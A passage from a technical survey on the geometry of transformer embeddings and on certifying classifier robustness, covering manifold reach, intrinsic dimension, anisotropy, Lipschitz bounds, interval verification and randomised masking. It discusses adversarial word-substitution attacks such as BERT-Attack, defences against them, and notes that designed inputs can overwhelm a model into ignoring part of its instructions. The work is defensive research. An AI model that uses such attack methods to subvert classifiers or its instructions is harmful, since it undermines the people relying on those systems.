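| 10° | 0.17 | 0.004 |

The points in the second row are about 6 times closer together, and their midpoint is about 35 times closer to the circle. The gap between the midpoint and the circle shrinks with the square of the distance between the points.

The general version of this rule uses the manifold's reach $\tau$. This is the largest number for which every point closer than $\tau$ to the manifold has a single nearest point on it. A circle's reach is its radius, because the centre is equally far from every point on the circle. A hairpin whose two arms are 0.1 apart has a reach of at most 0.05, however gently each arm curves. The mathematician Herbert Federer introduced the concept and proved that for any two points $p$ and $q$ on the manifold,

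$$\mathrm{dist}(q,\; p + T_p) \le \frac{\|q - p\|^2}{2\tau}$$

where $p + T_p$ is the tangent plane at $p$. The circle attains this bound exactly. Two points 60 degrees apart have a distance of 1, and the second lies 0.5 from the tangent line at the first.

If all the token vectors lie on a manifold with reach $\tau$, their weighted average is therefore within

$$\frac{1}{2\tau} \sum_j \alpha_j \|x_j - p\|^2$$

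of the tangent plane at $p$. The average stays close to the plane if the vectors with large weights are close to $p$. For a shift of length $\delta$ between two pooled vectors on such a manifold, the part outside the tangent plane is at most $\delta/(2\tau)$ of the whole, or 5 per cent when $\delta = 0.1\tau$.

By the earlier estimates, token vectors in BERT have a length of about 20 and are about 9 apart. If they lay on a sphere of radius 20, the midpoint of two vectors 9 apart would be 0.5 inside the sphere, and the midpoint of two vectors at right angles would be 5.9 inside. Attention can therefore move a vector off the manifold even for ordinary text, and being off the manifold isn't by itself evidence that an edit was unnatural.

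Curvature also separates two ways of measuring a shift. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, compare the straight-line distance $t$ with the distance $r$ along the manifold:

$$t^2 \approx r^2 - \frac{\kappa}{12}\, r^4$$

Here $\kappa$ measures curvature in the direction of travel and is 1 for the unit circle. At 60 degrees, the distance along the circle is 1.047 and the straight-line distance is 1. Two shifts with the same straight-line length can therefore correspond to different distances along the manifold, and the distance is longer in the more sharply curved direction. The difference is small for short moves on a gently curved surface. Across the hairpin, a straight-line step of 0.1 could correspond to a very long path along the manifold.

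### The ellipsoid that normalisation produces

The manifold assumption holds exactly for normalised vectors. Castin and colleagues point out that every output of layer normalisation lies on an ellipsoid centred on the bias $\beta$, with a shape that depends on the gain $\gamma$. (This ignores the small constant $\epsilon$, which puts the vectors very slightly inside.) With a gain of 1 and no bias, the ellipsoid is a sphere of radius 27.7 in BERT-base, and its reach is also 27.7. If the gains vary between 0.5 and 1, the reach could be as low as 6.9.

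This manifold is smooth but far from low-dimensional, with 766 dimensions out of 768. It also can't distinguish good edits from bad ones, because BERT normalises after its last step, which puts every final CLS vector on the ellipsoid, even for a string of random words. A mean-pooled vector is an average of points on the ellipsoid, so it lies inside unless those points all coincide. Normalisation in the middle of the network also returns each vector to an ellipsoid after averaging by attention has moved it off one.

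### Projections that fold a manifold

A projection that discards dimensions can fold a manifold onto itself. If we keep only the horizontal coordinate of the unit circle, the points at 60 and −60 degrees both become 0.5, although they were 1.73 apart. The projection also shrinks moves near the fold at 0 degrees. Going from 0 to 10 degrees covers a distance of 0.17 on the circle but changes the horizontal coordinate by only 0.015.

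A value matrix in BERT-base reduces token vectors from 768 dimensions to 64, so it could map distinct points on a manifold of token vectors to the same output. Such exact collisions are unlikely if the manifold has few dimensions. Hassler Whitney proved that almost every linear projection keeps the points of a compact $k$-dimensional manifold distinct if its output has at least $2k + 1$ dimensions. An output of 64 dimensions is therefore enough for manifolds of up to 31 dimensions.

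But a trained matrix isn't chosen at random, and points that stay distinct after projection can still end up very close together. The projected manifold may then have a much smaller reach than the original. Two edits that look quite different in the token vectors can become nearly identical in one head.

### Testing the vocabulary

In *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested whether the token embeddings of four language models could lie on a smooth manifold. They counted how many embeddings lie within a distance $r$ of a given token's embedding. On a $k$-dimensional manifold, this count grows roughly as $r^k$ for small $r$, so a log-log plot of the count against $r$ is a straight line with slope $k$. If the slope changes significantly at a radius below the manifold's reach, the test rejects the manifold hypothesis at that token.

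They also tested a weaker hypothesis, that the entries form a fibre bundle, which allows different dimensions at small and large scales. For example, the area of a long, narrow strip that lies within a circle of radius $r$ grows as $r^2$ while the circle fits inside the strip, but only as $r$ once the circle is wider than the strip. In a fibre bundle, the slope can fall as the radius grows but never rise, so a significant rise rejects this hypothesis too.

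| Model | Entries | Rejecting a manifold | Rejecting a fibre bundle | Median dimension, small radius | Median dimension, large radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2 | 50,257 | 68 | 19 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma7B | 32,016 | 33 | 1 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral7B | 32,016 | 40 | 3 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 108 | 5 |

The test rejected the manifold hypothesis for only 0.10 to 0.14 per cent of the tokens in each vocabulary, but a manifold must be regular everywhere, so one genuine exception is enough to rule it out. The lack of a rejection for the other tokens doesn't show that their neighbourhoods are regular. The tokens that failed were mostly word fragments or tokens that can only begin a word. Several of those that also failed the fibre bundle test, such as "affect" and "monitor", have more than one meaning or grammatical role. Robinson and colleagues suggest that such ambiguity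 produces the irregularities.

At the significance threshold of 0.001, chance alone would give about 50 rejections in GPT2 and 32 in Mistral7B without a correction for the number of tokens. Robinson and colleagues state that their p-values account for multiple testing, and the lists of individual tokens depend heavily on that correction. The overall result depends on it less, because the smallest p-value for each model is still below 0.01 if we treat it as uncorrected and multiply it by the number of tokens.

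The dimensions at small radii are also hard to interpret. With a slope of 389, increasing the radius by less than 3 per cent would raise the count from one token to GPT2's whole vocabulary, so such a slope describes a very narrow range of distances.

A rejection can also mean that the manifold bends sharply, rather than having a true corner or crossing. The test is valid only below the reach, which Robinson and colleagues estimated by looking at plots for a random sample of tokens. If the real reach is smaller than their estimate, a manifold could still fit the data, but only with high curvature. The distinction makes little difference for arguments about small edits, since Federer's bound is of little use when the reach $\tau$ is tiny.

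### From the vocabulary to pooled vectors

The test covers token embeddings before the model adds positions or applies attention, and all four models are decoders, so it doesn't establish whether an encoder's pooled vectors lie on a smooth manifold. An encoder could smooth out an irregularity in the embeddings, as the map from the cross to the line does, or create a new one by folding.

Robinson and colleagues argue that a longer context can't permanently remove irregularities. Their argument uses a lemma that if $X$ and $X \times Y$ are manifolds, then $Y$ is too. The lemma holds for smooth surfaces inside a Euclidean space, which is the case that matters here, but not for topological spaces in general. R. H. Bing constructed a space that isn't a manifold but whose product with a line is four-dimensional Euclidean space.

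They also prove that irregularities can reach a model's output. Suppose that the vocabulary entries lie in a manifold of $d$ dimensions, each vector has $\ell$ numbers, and the input has $w$ tokens. For a generic transformer, the outputs preserve the shape of the space of inputs, irregularities included, if we collect $m$ output tokens with

$$\frac{2wd}{\ell} < m \le w$$

A pooled vector is most like a single output, $m = 1$, so the condition becomes $w < \ell/(2d)$. With GPT2's 768-number vectors and its large-radius dimension of 14, the input could have at most 27 tokens. With the small-radius dimension of 389, the condition fails even for one token. The theorem therefore gives no general reason to expect the vocabulary's irregularities in the pooled vectors of long texts. Robinson and colleagues expect prompts with irregular tokens to produce less stable responses, but they infer this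 from the geometry and don't measure it.

Later work mostly makes weaker assumptions. Bernas and colleagues assume only that a smooth manifold approximates the vectors within each small neighbourhood. *Manifold Bandits* (2026), a method for choosing training prompts, requires only enough local regularity to group similar prompts.

Another alternative is a stratified space, which joins smooth pieces of different dimensions, like a sheet of paper with a thread attached. Li and Sarwate (2025), in *Unraveling the Localized Latents*, looked for such pieces in the last-layer vectors of 3,000 texts from six datasets. They used a trained model to sort the vectors into five groups, then counted the principal components needed to capture 75 per cent of each group's variance. For RoBERTa, the counts were 15, 11, 10, 13 and 5.

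These counts are weak evidence for a stratified space. The researchers fixed the number of groups in advance, and dividing almost any uneven cloud into five parts will produce parts with different counts. Principal components also measure how many flat directions a group spreads across, so a single curve that twists evenly through ten dimensions could have a count of eight. Li and Sarwate say they haven't yet worked out the mathematics of the structure.

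### How many dimensions do hidden vectors have?

Other studies measure intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the vectors vary locally. The TwoNN estimator compares each point's distance to its nearest neighbour, $r_1$, with its distance to the second nearest, $r_2$. If the points are evenly spread on a $k$-dimensional surface, then

$$P\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1} > \mu\right) = \mu^{-k}$$

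for any $\mu \ge 1$. On a line, the second neighbour is typically twice as far away as the first. In seven dimensions, it is typically only 10 per cent further away.

*Less is More* (2025) applied this estimator to neighbourhoods of 128 token vectors in the last layer of RoBERTa-base. On a set of dialogues, the local dimension had a median near 7, and half of the estimates lay between about 5.5 and 8. Replacing each token with [MASK] before computing its vector gave a similar distribution. This is compatible with the finding by Meng and colleagues that [MASK] vectors use directions that real words hardly use, because two surfaces can have the same dimension but extend in different directions.

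The absolute dimension estimates aren't very reliable. They depend on the sample size and the neighbourhood size. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each coordinate raised the estimate by more than one. The paper therefore relies on changes in dimension. Fine-tuning RoBERTa on one dataset lowered the local dimension for text from that dataset and barely affected it for other text. When a BERT model learned to classify emotions, its mean dimension fell from 9.94 to 7.25 after one pass through the training data, then rose to about 8 as the model began to overfit.

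*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) is the most favourable to smoothness. It reports that the hidden states of GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models lie on manifolds of about 15 to 22 dimensions with uniformly low curvature. Robinson and colleagues tested two of the same model families, but the results can both be right because they tested vocabulary entries, which are different vectors from hidden states.

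A low dimension isn't enough to show that a manifold exists. Jaca and colleagues estimated a single dimension for a vocabulary of about 150,000 entries, found it much lower than for random vectors, and inferred a low-dimensional manifold. But a sheet with a thread attached would also have a low estimated dimension, and it isn't a manifold. *Exploring the Stratified Space Structure of an RL Game* (2025) similarly objects to averaging local dimensions over a whole dataset, because the average describes the data well only if the dimension is the same everywhere. It found that the dimension varied in a model trained to play a game.

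Most of these measurements concern individual tokens. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) applies TwoNN to vectors of whole texts, separately for each task because the models receive a different prompt for each one. The dimension is the number of directions in which the vectors vary, and we would still need the reach to bound how far an edit moves a vector off the tangent plane.

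### Defences that move vectors back

Some methods have used the manifold assumption successfully. In *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Nguyen and Luu (2022) tried to protect classifiers from adversarial texts, in which an attacker swaps words until the prediction changes. They trained a generative network to imitate the CLS vectors of natural texts. For each new input, they generated random candidate vectors with this network and gave the classifier the one closest to the input's CLS vector.

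They also tested whether harmful edits leave the manifold. For IMDb reviews, they measured the distance from each CLS vector to its closest generated candidate. Replacing words with randomly chosen synonyms left the distribution of these distances almost unchanged. Replacing the same share of words using BERT-Attack clearly increased the distances for BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet.

This supports the claim that harmful edits leave the manifold, at least for this kind of attack. It is weaker evidence that synonyms cause short moves, because a vector can move far along a manifold without getting further from it. The attacks could change up to 10 per cent of a review, and the reviews average 314 words, so the experiment covers edits of around 30 words, not one.

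Attacked vectors may also lie far from typical ones for a simpler reason. A fine-tuned classifier tends to gather positive and negative reviews into separate clusters. An attack that stops as soon as the prediction changes would leave the vector near the boundary between them, where the generative network had few training examples. This would happen whether or not the clusters were smooth manifolds.

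The defence raised BERT's accuracy on attacked IMDb reviews from 1.0 to 33.7 per cent under BERT-Attack, and RoBERTa's from 0.1 to 51.6 per cent. Accuracy on unaltered reviews hardly changed. The defence wasn't the best in every test. For BERT on Yelp reviews under the same attack, it reached 28.6 per cent, while a method that trains on mixtures of synonyms reached 43.8 per cent.

Nguyen and Luu assumed that representations lie on several disconnected manifolds instead of one. When they used a generator that can only produce a connected set, BERT's accuracy under attack fell from 33.7 to 4.3 per cent. The fit worsened only modestly, with the average distance from the generated vectors rising from 3.1 to 3.7.

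Generating more candidates brings the projection closer to the original vector, but beyond a certain number, extra candidates slightly weakened the defence. Nguyen and Luu suggest that these come from improbable regions off the true manifold. The random choice of candidates may also make it harder for an attacker to see which word swaps are working, so the improvement in accuracy doesn't by itself confirm that representations lie on a manifold.

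An earlier method, *SSMBA* (Ng, Cho and Ghassemi, 2020), uses the manifold assumption to create extra training data. It masks some words, which is meant to move the sentence off the manifold, and then uses a masked language model to fill them in, which is meant to move it back on. "My dog is hairy" might become "my dog is [MASK]" and then "my dog is brown". On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the extra data raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 84.3 to 85.7 per cent on familiar kinds of text and from 80.6 to 82.4 per cent on unfamiliar ones.

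The manifold in SSMBA consists of natural texts, and returning a corrupted text to it doesn't preserve the meaning. The model could just as well fill in a masked word to produce "my dog is bald". Ng and colleagues therefore let a trained classifier relabel the new examples when necessary. Their gains show that plausible variations make useful training data, which could be true even if there were no smooth manifold.

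The two methods also classify similar edits differently. BERT-Attack, like SSMBA, takes its replacement words from a masked language model, so each word is plausible in its context. By SSMBA's criterion, the resulting text would be on the manifold of texts, but Nguyen and Luu found its CLS vector off their manifold of vectors. Much of the difference is probably because BERT-Attack selects the most damaging words. *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (2023), a successor, also uses a masked language model, but to detect adversarial texts, which it treats as off the manifold.

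### Why cosine shifts can look small

Language model vectors are often anisotropic, which means they concentrate in a narrow cone instead of spreading evenly in all directions. Even unrelated texts can then have high cosine similarity, so a large change in content may look negligible in cosine distance.

Suppose every text's vector is the sum of a common part of length 3 and a specific part of length 1, at right angles to each other. If two unrelated texts have specific parts at right angles, their full vectors have cosine 0.9. The table compares this pair with a text before and after an edit, where the two specific parts have cosine 0.8.

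| Measure | After the edit | Unrelated text | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance | 0.02 | 0.10 | 20% |
| Cosine distance without the common part | 0.20 | 1.00 | 20% |
| Euclidean distance | 0.63 | 1.41 | 45% |

An edit that moves the vector by a cosine distance of only 0.02 has covered a fifth of the cosine distance to an unrelated text. The edit covers a larger fraction of the Euclidean distance because, for vectors of equal length, cosine distance grows with the square of Euclidean distance. Removing the part that the vectors have in common doesn't change the Euclidean distance, since that part cancels when one vector is subtracted from the other.

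The same cosine can therefore mean different things in different models. Lee and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.885 after inserting text at the start of documents. That would be a very large shift in a model where unrelated documents have a cosine of 0.9, but a small one in a model where they have a cosine of 0.1.

Researchers disagree about the causes of anisotropy and the harm it does. Bernas and colleagues review work that attributes it to the training objective, the updates for rare words, or self-attention. Researchers at first treated anisotropy as a defect because it makes similarity scores less informative. Others later pointed out that a model that separates texts into clusters can't also spread them evenly, and that using fewer directions may help a large model to generalise.

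Their own explanation combines word frequency and training. They followed each vocabulary entry across training checkpoints and measured its typical distance from its average position. In decoders, frequent words stayed closer to their average position, with a correlation of about −0.5 between distance and log frequency. The pattern is much less clear for encoders, with correlations of −0.2 in the smaller EuroBERT model and 0.1 in the larger one. They also found that, in both encoders and decoders, training updates were unusually strong along directions in which activations already varied. Such updates would lengthen the vectors in a few directions and so make the cone narrower.

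Subtracting the average vector of a large set of texts removes the common part, but the result depends on which texts we choose. Subtraction also doesn't help if a few coordinates vary much more than the rest, because those coordinates dominate both Euclidean distance and the corrected cosine. Dividing each distance by the typical distance between unrelated texts, as in the comparison of pooling rules, also makes models easier to compare if we measure both distances in the same way.

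## Can a bound guarantee that the prediction stays the same?

To guarantee a prediction, we need to know how far an edit can move the pooled vector $z$ and how far $z$ would have to move to change the answer. The second distance is easy to compute for a linear classifier, which gives class $c$ the score $w_c \cdot z + b_c$ and predicts the class with the highest score. Suppose it predicts class $a$, with a margin of $m_c$ over class $c$. A shift $\Delta z$ changes that margin by $(w_a - w_c) \cdot \Delta z$, which can't be lower than $-\|w_a - w_c\|\,\|\Delta z\|$. The prediction therefore stays the same as long as

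$$\|\Delta z\| < \min_{c \ne a} \frac{m_c}{\|w_a - w_c\|}$$

The right-hand side is the distance from $z$ to the nearest decision boundary. The table shows the calculation for a news classifier that gives "sport" a score of 5.

| Rival class | Score | Margin | $\lVert w_a - w_c\rVert$ | Distance to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Science | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Any shift shorter than 1 leaves the prediction at "sport". The nearest boundary belongs to "science", although "business" has the higher score.

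The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a shift of length 10 that runs parallel to the boundaries leaves the prediction unchanged. A bound on $(w_a - w_c) \cdot \Delta z$ can therefore guarantee that more predictions stay the same than a bound on $\|\Delta z\|$ can. If we know only that no score can move by more than $\delta$, the margin must exceed $2\delta$ to guarantee the prediction, since the top score may fall by $\delta$ while another rises by $\delta$.

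### Multiplying the layer constants

The simplest bound on the shift multiplies the Lipschitz constants of the layers. If each of twelve layers has a constant of 3, the product is $3^{12} = 531{,}441$. By the earlier estimate, a word swap moves a token's starting vector by about 9, so the bound on the pooled vector's shift is about 4.8 million, even though that vector can move at most 55.4. The bound guarantees that the prediction stays "sport" only if the swap moves the starting vector by less than 0.000002.

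One reason for the excess is that different layers stretch different directions the most. Suppose odd layers triple the first coordinate and leave the second unchanged, while even layers do the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 3, but twelve of them stretch any vector by at most $3^6 = 729$.

The product also doesn't account for cancellation. Luo and colleagues give the rule that the constant of $f + g$ is at most the constant of $f$ plus that of $g$. If a branch computes $-0.5x$ and the residual connection adds $x$, the rule gives 1.5, but the true constant is 0.5. Over twelve such layers, the bound grows to 130 times the original difference, while the actual difference shrinks to 0.0002 times its original size.

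Finally, a Lipschitz bound must hold for every direction in 768 dimensions. Replacing a token can move its starting vector to only 29,999 other points, and none of them has to lie in the direction the network stretches most.

Bounding smaller pieces of the network doesn't solve the problem. Ataei (2026) proves in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* that methods which bound one operation at a time add up each operation's worst second-order error, even if no single input produces them all. For example, if $x^2 + y^2 \le 1$, then $x^2$ and $y^2$ can each reach 1, but their sum can't exceed 1. With 100 squares whose sum is at most 1, the separate bounds would add up to 100.

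Another approach is to design the network so that the product is small. Luo and colleagues describe several ways to make weight matrices orthogonal, so that they preserve the length of every vector and have a constant of 1. Attention and residual connections make this harder in a transformer. Even if every branch had a constant of 1, adding its input to its output would raise the bound to 2 per step. BERT-base has 24 such steps, so the product would be 2^24, or about 16.8 million. If the product for the whole network were 1, a swap of length 9 could still move the pooled vector by 9, so the bound would guarantee only predictions whose pooled vector is at least that far from a decision boundary.

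### A bound for changed tokenisation

Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, apply a Lipschitz bound to edits that leave the text itself unchanged. A tokeniser normally splits a string in one standard way, but the same vocabulary often allows others. "Revolution" could be one token, or it could be "re", "v", "ol" and "ution". When an attacker changes up to $k$ tokens, the paper limits the change in the output to

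$$K\, \|W\|\, \sqrt{2k}$$

Here $W$ is the vocabulary's embedding matrix, and $K$ is a Lipschitz constant for the rest of the model. $K$ comes from the one-layer theorem of Ennadir and colleagues, and the bound requires the same assumptions as that theorem.

The derivation represents each token as a column with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Replacing a token moves the 1 to another row, a change of length $\sqrt{2}$. Changes to different columns are orthogonal, so replacing $k$ tokens gives a total change of length $\sqrt{2k}$. The embedding matrix stretches this by at most $\|W\|$, and multiplying by the layer's constant gives the bound. The bound for changing four tokens is therefore twice the bound for changing one.

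For a single replacement, $\sqrt{2}\,\|W\|$ can greatly exceed the distance between two vocabulary entries. If the average of 30,000 entries is a vector of length 1, then $\|W\|$ is at least $\sqrt{30{,}000}$, or about 173, and $\sqrt{2}\,\|W\|$ is at least about 245. But the average cancels when we subtract one entry from another, so it adds nothing to the distance between them. We could instead compute the largest distance between any two entries and use that in the bound.

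A more serious problem is that the proof compares the two inputs column by column, as if they had the same length. The edits it is meant for split a token, which adds columns and moves all the later ones. If "revolution" opens a 100-token input, splitting it into four changes nearly every column, so the factor should be about $\sqrt{100}$, not $\sqrt{4}$. The square-root law is therefore sound for replacements at a fixed length, but not for splits. The theorem's formula for $K$ also lacks a factor of $n$, the input length, that appears in the proof.

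The bound doesn't explain the paper's experiments either, since $k$ describes the attacker, not the training. Steger and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on questions about the letters in words. After training with standard tokenisation, its accuracy was 94.0 per cent on standard inputs and 29.8 points lower on randomly chosen tokenisations. An attack that searched for harmful tokenisations cut accuracy to 6.1 per cent. When the model was trained on random tokenisations, sampled evenly among those with a given number of splits, its accuracy under the same kind of attack was 69.6 per cent.

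This is strong evidence that the training helps a decoder, but it is not a guarantee, because a better search might find tokenisations that lower accuracy further. In one of the paper's tests with a smaller model, accuracy under attack was 27 per cent when the search started from the standard tokenisation and 9 per cent when it started from a random one.

### Checking a list of substitutes

A guarantee for word substitution usually starts from a list of allowed substitutes for each word. *S-GBT* (2026), a training method for this problem, uses up to eight nearest neighbours among GloVe vectors. Allowing one change in a 128-word text then gives at most 1,024 edited texts, so we can run the encoder on all of them and get an exact answer without a bound. Allowing any of the 30,000 entries in BERT's vocabulary gives about 3.8 million texts, which takes a lot of computation but is possible. Allowing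 three changes from the eight-word lists gives up to 175 million texts, and allowing every word to change at once gives about $10^{122}$.

Researchers therefore bound all the combinations together. The interval method, which they applied to word substitution from 2019, goes through the network as follows:

1. For each position, record the lowest and highest value of every coordinate among the allowed words.
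2. Compute the lowest and highest possible output of each operation from the ranges of its inputs.
3. At the end, check whether the lowest possible margin over every rival class is above zero.

The ranges are valid, but they don't record which numbers occur together. Suppose one substitute gets an attention weight of 0.8 and has a value of 0.1, another gets a weight of 0.1 and has a value of 1, and all other tokens have a value of zero. The head's output is 0.08 with the first substitute and 0.1 with the second. The interval method combines the highest weight with the highest value, which gives an upper bound of 0.8.

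Linear relaxation keeps some of these connections by bounding each quantity with two linear functions of the input instead of two numbers. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes how these bounds pass through the network to its output. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - x/2$ ranges from 0 to 0.5 for $x$ between −1 and 1, but intervals give −0.5 to 1.5. ReLU lies between the lines $x/2$ and $(x+1)/2$ on this range, and subtracting $x/2$ from both gives exactly 0 to 0.5. Attention is harder to bound because it multiplies quantities that both vary, such as queries and keys, and each product needs its own linear bounds.

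For a single head, Ataei shows that we can compute the exact worst case for listed substitutes. Let $h_j$ be the component of token $j$'s value in the direction we care about. With a fixed query, the head's output in that direction exceeds $p$ exactly when $\sum_j e^{s_j}(h_j - p)$ is positive. Each token contributes its own term, so we can choose the worst substitute for each token separately. The worst case is the $p$ that solves

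$$\sum_j \max_{\text{options for } j} e^{s_j} (h_j - p) = 0$$

With 128 tokens and nine options each, counting the original word, checking a trial value of $p$ requires computing 1,152 terms instead of trying $10^{122}$ combinations. If the query token can change too, we repeat the calculation for each of its options. This works at the CLS position in the first layer but not in later layers, where each token's vector depends on the words chosen at all the other positions.

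Ataei also proves that the problem is NP-hard when the query varies and each token can be anywhere in a box, even with only two tokens. The difficulty comes from the product of query and key, not from the softmax. His approximate method gave tighter bounds than two standard linear relaxations on every head of GPT-2 small, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. The tests perturbed the normalised vectors of single heads, so the results don't certify the whole model's predictions.

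When a verifier fails to certify a prediction, the model may be fragile or the verifier's bound may be too loose. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) distinguishes these two causes by building test cases that are robust by design, so a failure to certify one must come from a loose bound. In one construction, a dominant token keeps a guaranteed share of the attention whatever the perturbation.

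Published scores need similar care. *S-GBT* reports accuracy under attack on 1,000 texts that the model classified correctly beforehand. Certified accuracy is the share of all test texts that a model classifies correctly and provably keeps correct. A model's true robustness is at least its certified accuracy and at most its accuracy under attack. The models in *S-GBT* are recurrent and convolutional networks, not transformers.

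### A vote over masked copies

Randomised masking avoids bounding the network. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) traces it to a 2020 defence for images that removed random pixels. Zeng and colleagues adapted it to text in 2021 by replacing random words with [MASK].

The method keeps $s$ of the $n$ words, chosen at random, masks the rest and classifies the result. It repeats this many times and returns the class with the most votes. Suppose an attacker replaces $d$ words. Whenever the mask hides all of them, the masked copies of the original and edited texts are identical, so they get the same vote. The votes can differ only when at least one changed word is visible, which has probability

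$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{n-d}{s} \Big/ \binom{n}{s}$$

No class's share of the votes can change by more than $\Delta$, so the winner stays the same if it leads every rival by more than $2\Delta$. With two classes, this means a share above $0.5 + \Delta$. For a single changed word, $\Delta$ is $s/n$, the fraction of words kept. The table gives the share of votes that the winner needs in a text of 100 words.

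| Words kept | 1 changed | 3 changed | 5 changed | 10 changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55.0% | 64.4% | 73.0% | 91.6% |
| 10 | 60.0% | 77.3% | 91.6% | impossible |
| 30 | 80.0% | impossible | impossible | impossible |

If each word is masked independently with probability $\beta$, the same reasoning gives $\Delta = 1 - \beta^d$. The same form appears in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025).

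The guarantee holds for any replacement words and any network, but it requires hiding most of the text. To protect against ten changes, the classifier has to reach the right answer in more than nine out of ten masked copies, each showing only 5 words out of 100. This may work for a long film review that repeats its verdict. It can't and shouldn't work for the texts of Marion and colleagues, where one adjective determines the label. The classifier also needs training on heavily masked text. *RobustMask* (2025), which applies the idea to search rankings, fine-tunes its model on such text.

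Choosing 10 words out of 100 gives about $1.7 \times 10^{13}$ possible masks, too many to try, so the method samples some and computes a confidence interval for the vote share. If 1,000 sampled copies all agree, the true share is at least 99.3 per cent with 99.9 per cent confidence. The guarantee covers only the vote. A single run on the unmasked text may still change its answer, and the pooled vector may move any distance the encoder allows.

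*CluCERT* tries to certify more changes by filling the masked positions with similar words, so that the classifier receives fluent text. It then groups the filled texts by meaning and counts votes only from the largest group. Wang and colleagues report stronger guarantees than earlier methods, but several steps weaken the argument. The synonyms depend on the words they replace, so if an attacker has changed "thoughtful" to "rude", the filled texts can differ even when the mask covers the changed position, and the formula for $\Delta$ no longer applies.

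The method also multiplies $\Delta$ by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 to account for the stability of the filled-in text. A value below 1 is valid only if, for every allowed edit, visible changes alter at most that share of the votes. Masking was supposed to make such claims about the network unnecessary. The guarantee also counts changes only among the most informative words, which a language model selects beforehand. One change to the original text could alter that selection and replace several of those words.

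Masking with fixed positions covers replacements but not insertions, because insertions shift the words that follow. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* describes work that certifies against inserted text and added suffixes by deleting random tokens instead of masking them.

### Proving that part of the input has no effect

In *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs*, Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron (2025) fix most of the input and ask whether the remaining tokens can change the predicted token. They call the model overwhelmed by the fixed text if the prediction is the same for every choice of the remaining tokens. Their transformer has one layer, and every position can attend to every other, as in an encoder. They take its output from a fixed last token, which plays much the same role as CLS.

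The proof first bounds every logit that the last token can give to any position. These limits determine the most attention that the free tokens can get together:

$$\frac{E_{\text{free}}^{\max}}{E_{\text{fixed}}^{\min} + E_{\text{free}}^{\max}}$$

Here $E$ is a sum of exponentiated logits, with the largest possible value used for the free tokens and the smallest for the fixed ones. If 500 fixed tokens have logits of at least 0 and 40 free tokens have logits of at most 1, the free tokens get at most 18 per cent of the attention. The algorithm uses this maximum share to limit how far the attention output can move. It then adds the effects of normalisation, the residual connection and the feed-forward network to get a limit on the change in any output score. If that limit is less than half the gap between the top two scores, the prediction can't change.

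This resembles Hahn's argument that a token's influence fades in long inputs, but it uses values from the trained model instead of an unspecified constant. An overwhelmed model must fail at any task whose answer depends on the free tokens, such as PARITY. The paper also warns that text that overwhelms a model could make it ignore part of its instructions.

Stambler and colleagues tested a narrower claim in their experiments, letting the free tokens vary only in order. They trained a one-layer model on news articles and used short passages from *Hamlet* and *The Old Man and the Sea*. With fixed texts of up to 500 tokens, they could prove for some inputs that no reordering changed the prediction. The bound on the change stayed roughly flat up to about 180 tokens, then dropped sharply at that length and again near 350.

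Reordering is easier to handle because it doesn't change the normalisation used by Stambler and colleagues, who compute the mean and variance of each coordinate across positions. Standard layer normalisation computes them within each token's vector. With that version, the free tokens couldn't alter the normalised vectors of the fixed ones before attention, so part of the bound would be unnecessary. Stambler and colleagues could extend the proof to deeper models by multiplying Lipschitz constants, but they consider the resulting bounds too loose to be useful.
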